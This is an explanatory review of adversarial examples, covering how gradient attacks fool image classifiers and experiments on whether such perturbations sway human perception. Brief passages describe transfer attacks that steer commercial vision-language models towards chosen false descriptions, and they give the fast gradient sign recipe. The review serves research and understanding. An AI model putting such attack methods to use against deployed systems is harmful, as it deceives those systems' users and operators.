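# Adversarial examples for humans: whether crafted inputs can fool people as they fool image classifiers

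## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as one for a person?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to make a system get it wrong, when the system handled the original correctly. The term comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "panda" or "school bus", where the change is often too faint for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could alter every picture they tried so that it was mislabelled. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have since asked whether human perception has a similar weakness. Their answers differ partly because they mean different things by the term.

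### From pixel values to a wrong label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer outputs one score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

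Training requires this whole calculation to be differentiable. A loss function J is high when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to the weights shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, an attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

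Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. For an image i with correct label l, the change to add is

δ = ε · sign(∇ᵢ J(i, l)),

which moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever hurts more. To aim at one particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class instead and steps so as to reduce it. Their illustration became the standard picture of the subject. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence; after a perturbation with ε = 0.007 it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the percentages stand in the caption of a radiology primer, *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the image). A change of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

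Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across pixels. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of all n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.007 and n = 150,528, that is roughly 1,050 times the average weight, although no pixel has changed visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel; if all the weights were equally large, the typical shift would be under 3 times the average weight. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast in handwritten digits. A network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but computed changes with around a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

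Current systems still have this weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identify an altered photograph of a panda as a dog when describing it in free text.

### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the definition in the form that machine-learning researchers use. Let f be the classifier and i an image that it labels correctly, so that f(i) = l. Then i + δ is an adversarial example if

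f(i + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the double bars denote its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker may use. This version is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t beforehand and needs f(i + δ) = t.

The subscript p indicates which measure of size applies, and the choice can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. One perturbation changes them by +2, −2 and +2. Its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, is 2. Its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is √12, or about 3.5. A second perturbation adds 3 to the last pixel and leaves the others alone, so both its norms equal 3. The second perturbation is therefore larger by the L∞ norm but smaller by the L2 norm. A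 limit on the L∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on the L2 norm also allows large changes to a few pixels, such as a stroke that turns one digit into another.

Papers also differ in their scales. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an L∞ budget of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. If an attacker changes every colour channel of every pixel in a 224 × 224 image by the full 0.01, the L2 norm of the change is about 3.9. For comparison, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical L2 distance between two unrelated photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures, at about 130.

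The definition requires δ to be small but doesn't require it to be invisible, and no norm measures visibility directly. In the detection trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at spotting the weakest perturbations but much better at spotting the strongest. The paper suggests that an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is common in research on machines, may already be too easy to notice.

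### Attacks without access, and training against them

The gradient method is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. The attacker can instead send the target many inputs and learn from its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a surrogate model that can be inspected and hope that it also fools the target. When an example built on one model fools another, this is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer from the start, even between networks trained on separate sets of images.

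Transfer is often strong but seldom complete. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), images built on the network DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same family, from 74.80% to 8.45%. Images built on the same network cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16, which has a quite different design, only from 83.80% to 53.05%. Better methods narrow that gap. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built images on freely available surrogate models, without querying the targets during construction, and steered ten leading commercial models towards a chosen false description 77.1% of the time on average. Transfer matters for attacks on people because the human brain is a black box whose design differs from that of every available surrogate.

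The main defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the network while it is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. Small perturbations fool the resulting "robustified" network less often. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early test on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robustness is harder to achieve on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 30 robustified networks for ImageNet and found a mean accuracy of 73.12% on ordinary images and 46.69% under attack, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. On ordinary images, they scored on average 8.5 percentage points below networks of the same design without adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned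 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong networks, the best of which kept 62.3% accuracy under the same budget.

Such figures depend on how strong the attack was. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found that most of the earlier robustness claims were too high by more than ten percentage points. Claims about human robustness call for similar caution, because nobody has tested people with attacks nearly as thorough.

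### Putting a person in the place of the classifier

Wichmann and Geirhos apply the definition to human vision by letting f stand for what a viewer reports. In their example, ResNet-50, a widely used network, labels a photograph of bananas a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the perturbation, with an L∞ budget of only 0.01. A comparable human adversarial example would be a version of the photograph, within the same budget, that made a person report a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos think this is impossible, and call that claim the crocodile conjecture.

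An adversarial example for a person would have to meet three requirements. The attack must work on any picture that people normally recognise, because networks can be fooled on practically every image. The change must be small; otherwise the attacker could simply paste in a crocodile. And the viewer must give the wrong answer under fair conditions. Wichmann and Geirhos would accept errors in a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture in the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They would not accept errors that appear only when an image flashes by at the edge of vision, since people make plenty of errors there even with unaltered images.

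The last requirement, f(i + δ) ≠ l, is harder to apply to people. A classifier in normal use gives the same answer to the same pixels every time, but a person's answers vary from one showing to the next and depend on what came before. A single mistaken "crocodile" is therefore not enough. Viewers who reliably named the original must now reliably name something else. A reliable shift in preference is a weaker finding. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. Perturbations designed for networks shifted their choices, but people could make those choices without mistaking the object for something else.

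If a perturbation within the budget made viewers reliably report a yellow pepper where they had seen bananas, it would count as an untargeted adversarial example for that image. But it would not refute the conjecture, which is about turning arbitrary images into arbitrary categories.

Because of these requirements, Wichmann and Geirhos reject several kinds of picture that other writers have called adversarial. The first kind is images that are simply hard to classify, such as the unmodified photographs in the well-known dataset "Natural Adversarial Examples". Nobody computed a δ for these photographs, and there is no easy original that the viewer got right.

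They also exclude ambiguous images. The duck-rabbit drawing supports two readings, so a viewer who reports a rabbit has made no error, and the trick depends on that one drawing. They treat a picture resembling both a cat and a dog, from early versions of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), the same way. This is harder to justify, because the cat-dog came from an attack on a photograph, whereas an artist drew the duck-rabbit to be ambiguous. If an attacker could do the same to any photograph with tiny changes, the results could still be harmful even if they were ambiguous. The exclusion rests on the requirement that an attack work generally, which one striking picture does not meet.

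Visual illusions are the most obvious candidates, since they reliably cause errors in attentive viewers. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that a human adversarial example, if one existed, might count as a new sort of illusion, but they deny that illusions count as adversarial examples. The Kanizsa triangle, in which notched discs make people see the edges of a triangle that nobody drew, works only with that arrangement of shapes. It provides no method for altering a holiday snapshot so that viewers see something else. The distinction seems right under the strict definition, which concerns whether such errors lie close to every ordinary image. It doesn't settle the broader question of whether people can be fooled, since illusions do show that perception has systematic errors.

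### The looser sense

Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly relaxed the definition. "Fooling images" are patterns that contain no recognisable object but that a network classifies with high confidence; KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* distinguishes them from adversarial examples. Some researchers search for camera angles from which a network misidentifies an object and call these "adversarial viewpoints". Reznik and colleagues used a picture generator to produce images on which two networks disagree; these images have no original, so there is no δ. "Unrestricted" adversarial examples drop the norm limit but are still meant to look authentic. But *SCOOTER* (2025) collected over 30,000 ratings from people and found that they easily tell these images from authentic ones.

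The case for relaxing the limit on pixel changes is even stronger for people. An attacker who wants to cause a false belief or a bad decision has no reason to respect such a limit, and the victim normally never sees the unaltered original. Pixel norms are also a poor guide to how different two pictures look. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels produces a large norm but hardly any visible difference. Many of the failures one might worry about involve speech, text or a sequence of choices, which have no agreed equivalent of "0.01 per pixel". A reply to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the concern that human values may already have adversarial examples, which makes sense only if the term is defined loosely. Under a loose definition, an adversarial example for humans is any input that an optimisation process has shaped and that causes a failure of perception or judgement.

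The drawback of the loose definition is its breadth. A misleading advertisement qualifies if its makers tested fifty versions and kept the one that deceived the most customers. It is unsurprising that such examples exist, and they do not show that people share the peculiar brittleness of networks.

It also leaves open what counts as a failure. For machines, human judgement supplies the right answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that people call an input adversarial when it looks normal to them and the network disagrees. That standard doesn't work when the target is a person. If an altered photograph of a cat makes everyone see a dog, one could say that everyone is wrong, or that the photograph has become a picture of a dog. The strict definition avoids this problem by allowing only small changes, since a picture of bananas plausibly remains one after a change of 1% per pixel. Under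 the loose definition, the right answer has to come either from the facts of the matter or from what the same person would conclude with more time and information.

Both senses are useful, but failing to distinguish them has caused much of the confusion in this literature. From here on, "strict" refers to Wichmann and Geirhos's definition, in which a small perturbation to an arbitrary starting image reliably makes an attentive viewer report it wrongly. "Loose" refers to any optimised input that causes a failure, whatever its size or medium.

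## Do images built to fool ordinary networks also sway people?

Researchers don't have the weights of a human brain, but they can still test whether adversarial images transfer to people. They build an image to fool networks, show it to people, and check whether people's answers shift in the same direction as the networks' answers. The main experiments of this kind used ordinary networks, meaning networks without adversarial training. Researchers asked participants quite different questions across these experiments, and much of the disagreement about the results is over which question is the right one to ask.

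### A glimpse lasting 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never seen. For their main comparison they kept only the images that fooled all ten. They also placed a simulated retina in front of the networks, which blurred each picture increasingly towards its edges. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a viewer would miss fine changes near the edge of the picture. They based the amount of blur on measurements of the macaque visual system and on the distance between viewer and screen. Because the blur is differentiable, the attack could compute gradients through it and so produce changes that a human eye can register.

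Thirty-eight people took part. In each session, they pressed one of two buttons to sort pictures from one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared at the centre of the screen for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the processing of the picture. The attack pushed each picture towards the other category of its pair, changing each pixel value by at most 32 on the scale from 0 to 255 (an L∞ limit of 32), which is enough for people to notice.

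Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so extra errors alone would prove little. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its size and statistics but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to build the images, the original attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed the prediction on at most 1.5% of images.

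People showed a much smaller difference in the same direction. They picked the wrong category more often when the perturbation was aligned with the picture than when it was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues, who also report these data, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the gap. Counting each participant once for every pair of categories they worked on, 61 of 91 were less accurate with aligned perturbations. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people's accuracy fell by less than 10% even compared with unaltered pictures, whereas the networks were confidently wrong.

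In a further condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants had to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after the attack had pushed the image towards one of the two. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40, and Elsayed and colleagues filtered the images less strictly, keeping those that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. For all three pairs of categories, participants chose the attacker's target more often than chance, though the bias was reliable only when they answered quickly. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that the perturbations pull people towards a particular category, because an aeroplane has no cat-like features for the noise to hide. But since neither answer was correct, nobody in this condition gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one.

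The rise in errors on the real cats and dogs is harder to interpret. A perturbation computed for one photograph of a cat may simply cover the parts that distinguish it from a dog, while the same perturbation upside down mostly falls elsewhere. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this concern, and their follow-up does not rule it out. When 50 other people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they also made more errors with the aligned perturbations, 13.5% against 8.9%. This would be expected if the noise hid part of the animal, but it might also mean that the attack has some effect on people even when they are not hurried.

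There are other reasons for caution. Cats and dogs already look alike, as do broccoli and cabbage, so these results are little evidence about whether people could be made to see bananas as a crocodile. The perturbation limit of 32/255 is four times 8/255, which may already be too easy to notice. Participants also made many mistakes on the unaltered pictures. Elsayed and colleagues intended this, because a small effect cannot show up when everyone is always right, but it means that people were often close to guessing, and a weak cue can change a guess. The images were also shown for less than the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Wichmann and Geirhos require for a fair test.

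Elsayed and colleagues had a second reason for short displays. The brain sends signals backwards as well as forwards between its visual areas. A brief, masked picture leaves less time for the backward signals, which should make human processing more like a single pass through a network. However, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) looked at which individual images people and networks find hard, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. If they are right, shortening the display removes less of the difference between people and networks than the 2018 design assumed.

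Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object, which is why they specify "time-limited" humans in their paper's title.

### Guessing what the machine answered

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, dropped the time limit and changed the question. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to work out what those labels were. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 participants. Several used fooling images, such as a golden blob that AlexNet, an influential early network, labelled "bagel". Others used altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects such as an orange whose surface texture made a network classify it as a power drill. In experiment 3b, participants were told nothing about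 guessing a machine's label and answered "What is this?" by choosing from a list.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues went back to the same data and calculated the average percentage of pictures on which a participant matched it. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Experiment | Choice | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing |
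|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Eight images resembling TV static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
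| 7 | 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Experiment 3a shows how this happens. Participants saw 48 pictures and chose from 48 labels, so someone guessing at random would average one match with the classifier's labels. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the classifier, and so did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that a group guessing at random would score about 45% on this measure. About 26% would get two or more matches, and half of the 37% with a single match make up the rest. Among the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b, none matched the classifier on even half of the pictures.

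A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, makes a related correction to Experiment 1. If each participant has to beat chance by a statistically reliable margin, the share who do so drops from 98% to 81.2%, which is still most of them. So the agreement between people and networks is real, and the dispute is about its size and source.

The agreement between people and the network comes largely from a minority of the pictures. One of the 48 fooling images, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. Others have a colour or repeating pattern that fits the network's label but also fits several other labels. On 21 of the 48 images, people matched the network no more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features, and they ran five experiments to test this.

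The first experiment used ten of the fooling images and offered wrong labels that also plausibly fit each image. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve that the network classified as a volcano with over 99% confidence. Participants could choose from "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano", all of which plausibly go with an orange curve. The network had chosen "volcano" from a thousand labels that included the other three. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Another group saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives and agreed 49.8% of the time.

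The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. For each of the ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues had several fooling images that the network classified with equal confidence. When they used the ones that people had rated least like the category, people's agreement with the network fell below chance. They also made new static-like images with a standard attack, and people could not reliably match any of them to its label. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance matching for all eight of their static-like images, which were made with a different algorithm. There seems to be no general answer for adversarial images as a class.

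The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues bears on an idea that Elsayed and colleagues relied on, that images which fool many networks are more likely to fool people. It used 20 fooling images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed. When the alternative labels were carefully chosen, people again matched the networks slightly less often than chance. Any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. The images were made without a simulated retina and were not altered photographs, so the result does not contradict the 2018 findings, but it does show that networks can agree on a label without people agreeing with them.

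Even if people had matched the machine every time, that would not show that they were fooled. In the experiment on digits, a participant could recognize a 4 and still say which other digit a machine might have taken it for. To do this well, the participant has to keep the right answer and the machine's mistake apart. The blog reanalysis makes a similar point about the instructions, arguing that people who know a picture was misclassified will search it for whatever might have caused the mistake.

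Zhou and Firestone accept much of this. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog although nobody takes it for one. A network cannot express the difference because it must assign one of its labels to every image, and neither could participants once they had to choose from a list. Experiment 3b comes closer to testing perception because participants were asked what the picture is. But a golden blob is not a picture of anything in particular, so participants had no correct answer to abandon. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the panda that a network labelled "gibbon", even in a forced choice.

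The experiments establish only that people can see some of the features that lead networks to a wrong label and associate those features with that label. Without some such overlap, it is hard to see how an image built to fool networks could sway a person.

### Two versions of one photograph, with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) returned to ordinary photographs and small perturbations. The first of their five main experiments is the one with the 63-millisecond displays, which they say first appeared in Elsayed and colleagues (2018). It has the same 38 participants, so the new evidence begins with Experiment 2.

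Anyone shown a slightly altered photograph of a vase will say "vase", so asking people to name the object will not reveal whether the perturbation also faintly suggests a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, left them on the screen until the participant chose, and asked something like "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions show the same vase, so they differ only in their perturbations.

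They built the images using a set of six networks, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. The participants worked online, with 389 in Experiment 2, 396 in Experiment 3 and 389 in Experiment 4. Each completed 104 trials, including eight checks with an obvious answer, such as a choice between unaltered images of a cat and a dog. Anyone who failed the checks was excluded.

The three experiments used different kinds of second image in the pair, and each was meant to rule out an explanation that another left open.

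In Experiment 2, one version of a cat photograph was altered to raise networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. Asking which version looks more cat-like is natural when both show a cat. However, the attack might work just by sharpening one picture and blurring the other, so participants could be choosing the clearer picture.

Experiment 3 used photographs that did not show the target at all. One version of each photograph carried a perturbation towards a target such as "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. The two perturbations have the same size and statistics, so general effects like sharpening should be about equal in both versions. Mirroring is a stricter control than the upside-down flip used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom. The unmirrored version still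 looked more distorted to people, so Veerabadran and colleagues ran a separate control, which found that participants weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture.

Experiment 4 deals with that problem more directly. Participants saw two versions of an image, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always preferred the more distorted picture, or the sharper one, would give the same answer to both questions and show no bias overall, but participants' answers changed with the question. The drawback is that participants had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have understood these in different ways.

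In all three experiments, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks'. Averaged over the four budgets, people made the predicted choice 53% to 55% of the time in Experiment 2 and 55% to 57% of the time in Experiments 3 and 4, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The bias grew with the budget, but it was already reliable at the smallest one, where no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

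The effect on people at that budget was small. In Experiment 4 with ε = 2, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to build the images did so on 85.3%. On a simple model in which the perturbation settled the choice on some trials and the rest were coin tosses, it settled about 4% of trials for people and about 71% for the network. Lapses of attention will have lowered the human figure a little, but Veerabadran and colleagues attribute most of the gap to real differences between human vision and the networks.

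Participants did not notice the influence. They typically felt their choices were arbitrary, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a summary by two of the researchers. Psychologists have long known that people can use signals too weak to give them any confidence, and a forced choice is a standard way to reveal their influence.

The bias was spread fairly evenly across the pictures in Experiment 4, so a few odd images did not produce it. Among perturbations of the same budget, more visible ones did not sway people detectably more than less visible ones. An image's effect on people correlated only weakly with its effect on a network (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments), so an attacker who picked images by their effect on a network would have little idea which ones would sway people most.

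In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Both kinds biased people's choices. When participants saw one of each, with a perturbation budget of 16, they clearly tended to choose the self-attention version as looking more like the target class, such as cat or bird. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges in the photograph, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of the edges in the perturbation. Perhaps the attack draws a faint outline that people respond to because it resembles part of the target.

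Even if these images sway people, it isn't obvious that anyone in these experiments made a mistake. A person who is asked which of two vases is more cat-like and picks the one with a trace of cat-like structure has given a sensible answer, arguably the correct one. The strict definition requires people to misname the altered picture. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this too, and people who had to classify a single altered image made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The experiments are good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns in photographs, but not that small perturbations from ordinary networks change what people see.

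Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a weak bias could matter if it acted on a large population, and they wonder whether someone could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They did not test this. They measured a bias of a few percentage points when people compared two versions of a picture and answered a question that the attacker had prepared for. A newspaper reader sees only one version and has much other information about the politician, so there is no reason to expect an effect of the same size on opinions or votes.

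### Comparisons since then

More recent comparisons of people and networks used other images and tasks, so they bear on these findings indirectly. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), several earlier comparisons on adversarial or corrupted images generally found systematic differences between people and models, with or without a time limit. Such differences fit a bias of a few percentage points much better than a shared vulnerability. Even robustified networks can predict people's choices poorly. Reznik and colleagues tested four leading ones on pictures designed to make each disagree with another model. The networks predicted people's choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

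*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks do fool people, and explicitly contrasts this with the finding of Elsayed and colleagues for viewers with enough time. A comment from one participant suggests a reason: the attack had made the image very confusing, by changing its meaning or by blurring part of the object into the background. In such cases the attack may have damaged or replaced the object, which again raises the question of whether the original label is still right. The same question arises for *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), in which an attack on a model designed to resist small perturbations, with a budget of only 8/255, led most viewers to call a picture of a house a road.

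## Can a small change to an image make people see a different object?

The perturbations from ordinary networks shifted people's choices by a few percentage points and left the objects recognisable. Perturbations from robustified networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used these networks to alter photographs of animals, and most viewers then named a different animal.

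They had reason to expect this. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns, so an attack on a robustified network has to change something more substantial in the picture. Other researchers had noticed that the resulting images often look meaningful to people, and recordings from monkey neurons gave similar evidence. Moderately small perturbations still fool robustified networks, so if those networks resemble human vision closely enough, the same perturbations should also fool people.

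### Nine animals, 200 milliseconds

Gaziv and colleagues used photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They computed the perturbations on four versions of the network ResNet-50, which they call guide models. One had ordinary training, and three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The attack changed the pixels in many small steps along the gradient of the guide's loss, shrinking the perturbation whenever it exceeded its budget. For each photograph, they made one untargeted version and eight targeted versions, one for each of the other categories. They did not use human responses to make the images.

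The 119 participants worked online. They pressed a button at the centre of the screen, which drew their gaze there, and a picture then appeared in the same place for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it. After a short blank, nine labelled buttons appeared in random positions, and participants took as long as they liked to choose the best description. This gave them a much better chance to see the picture than the masked 63-millisecond displays used in 2018. In follow-up experiments, varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on rushing people.

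About 90% of people's answers to untargeted images did not name the original animal when the guide was trained at a budget of 3 and the perturbation budget was 30. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same budget, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can withstand random noise of this size. The errors therefore depend on the pattern of the change, not just its size.

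The untargeted result of 90% does not, on its own, show whether people saw another animal or an unrecognisable mess. Someone who recognised nothing in a picture and guessed among nine buttons would miss the original animal eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

The targeted images are better evidence. Participants picked the attacker's chosen animal about 60% of the time, after a correction for random button presses. Random guessing would produce that choice about 11% of the time, and someone who still recognised the original would hardly ever make it. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, as far as the same budget allowed. People reported the target in these blends no more often than in unaltered pictures.

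The method also worked on photographs and categories that the guide had not learned from. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. The method worked less well on average for nine new target categories, each defined only by 60 example pictures. Some images combined two targets, such as a frog and a bird, so that people's answers were divided between them.

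Participants had to choose one of nine animals, which weakens the experiment. Someone who saw a dog with a frog-like face, or a badly damaged photograph of a dog, could not say so. Some of the 60% may therefore have chosen the closest option. This can't explain most of the effect, because the answers followed the attacker's choice across eight different targets for the same photograph.

People were still harder to fool than the networks, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large to make errors as often as a second robustified network that wasn't used to build the images. Gaziv and colleagues call the nearby images "wormholes" because a short move through the space of possible pictures takes the viewer to a very different category. They take the 60% result to suggest that several target categories, but not always all of them, are usually close to a given picture.

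### The crocodile conjecture on the same scale

In their crocodile conjecture, Wichmann and Geirhos claim that changing each pixel value by at most 1% cannot make people see bananas as a crocodile. The wormholes seem at first to refute this conjecture.

Wichmann and Geirhos support the conjecture by arguing that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which tiny perturbations cannot change much. There is good evidence that people rely on shape. In an earlier experiment by Geirhos and others, people saw pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the object by its shape, whereas ordinary networks leaned towards the texture. Wichmann and Geirhos also note that adversarially trained networks rely on shape more than ordinary ones do, though still less than people. This may be part of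 why they make better guides, since a perturbation that fools them is more likely to alter the shapes that people use.

To compare the two claims, their budgets have to be on one scale. Gaziv and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The largest possible L2 distance between two such images, from entirely black to entirely white, is √150,528, or about 388. Dividing an L2 norm by 388 gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. For a budget of 30, this is

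30 / 388 ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7% of the full range, about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The conjecture's 1% limit caps the L2 norm at about 3.9, so the budget of 30 is nearly eight times as large.

| Claim or result | Change per value | L2 norm at 224 × 224 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | at most 0.8% | at most 3.0 | Slight bias between two versions of a picture |
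| Wichmann and Geirhos, the conjecture | at most 1% | at most 3.9 | No "crocodile" for bananas (predicted) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, success first above 10% | 2.3% (root mean square) | about 9 | Just over 10% name the target |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main result | 7.7% (root mean square) | 30 | About 60% name the target |

The two claims are therefore compatible. Even the most efficient guide needed an L2 budget of about 9 before more than 10% of answers named the chosen target, while the conjecture allows at most 3.9. An L2 budget of 3.9 also permits larger changes concentrated in a few places, which the conjecture does not allow, and the guide still fell short of 10% at that budget.

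This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The result covers only perturbations generated with one family of networks, which Gaziv and colleagues stress are imperfect models of human vision. A better model might yield smaller perturbations that work. The clearest evidence so far that perturbations this small affect people at all comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who found that changes of at most 2 levels in 255 moved paired choices to 52%, a much weaker effect than making people see a different object.

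The budget of 30 is small only compared with the typical distance of about 130 between unrelated photographs. Within that budget, an attacker could change a tenth of the values by about 24% of the full range each.

Some networks would also do well under the 1% limit, so the difference between people and the best-defended networks looks more like one of degree. Wichmann and Geirhos chose a limit at which an ordinary ResNet-50 is easy to fool, and they regard the absence of such failures in people as a deep difference between human vision and networks. However, the most robust of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues examined labelled 79.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 62.3% under a strong attack that could change each value by up to 1.6%. The attack failed on nearly four in five of the pictures that the network had originally got right, even though any wrong label would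 have counted as a success. It would have failed at least as often with a 1% limit and one prescribed wrong label. If an attack must work on practically any picture, this network has no such weakness at 1% either.

Wichmann and Geirhos, who write that they "would love to be proven wrong", ask for a test in which people must choose between "banana" and "crocodile" under fair viewing conditions, but nobody appears to have published one. Gaziv and colleagues came close to those viewing conditions, but they used animals, nine answer choices and an L2 limit on the size of the change. They tried an L∞ limit only informally. The images looked similar, and guide models trained with that limit were clearly weaker at producing a chosen target.

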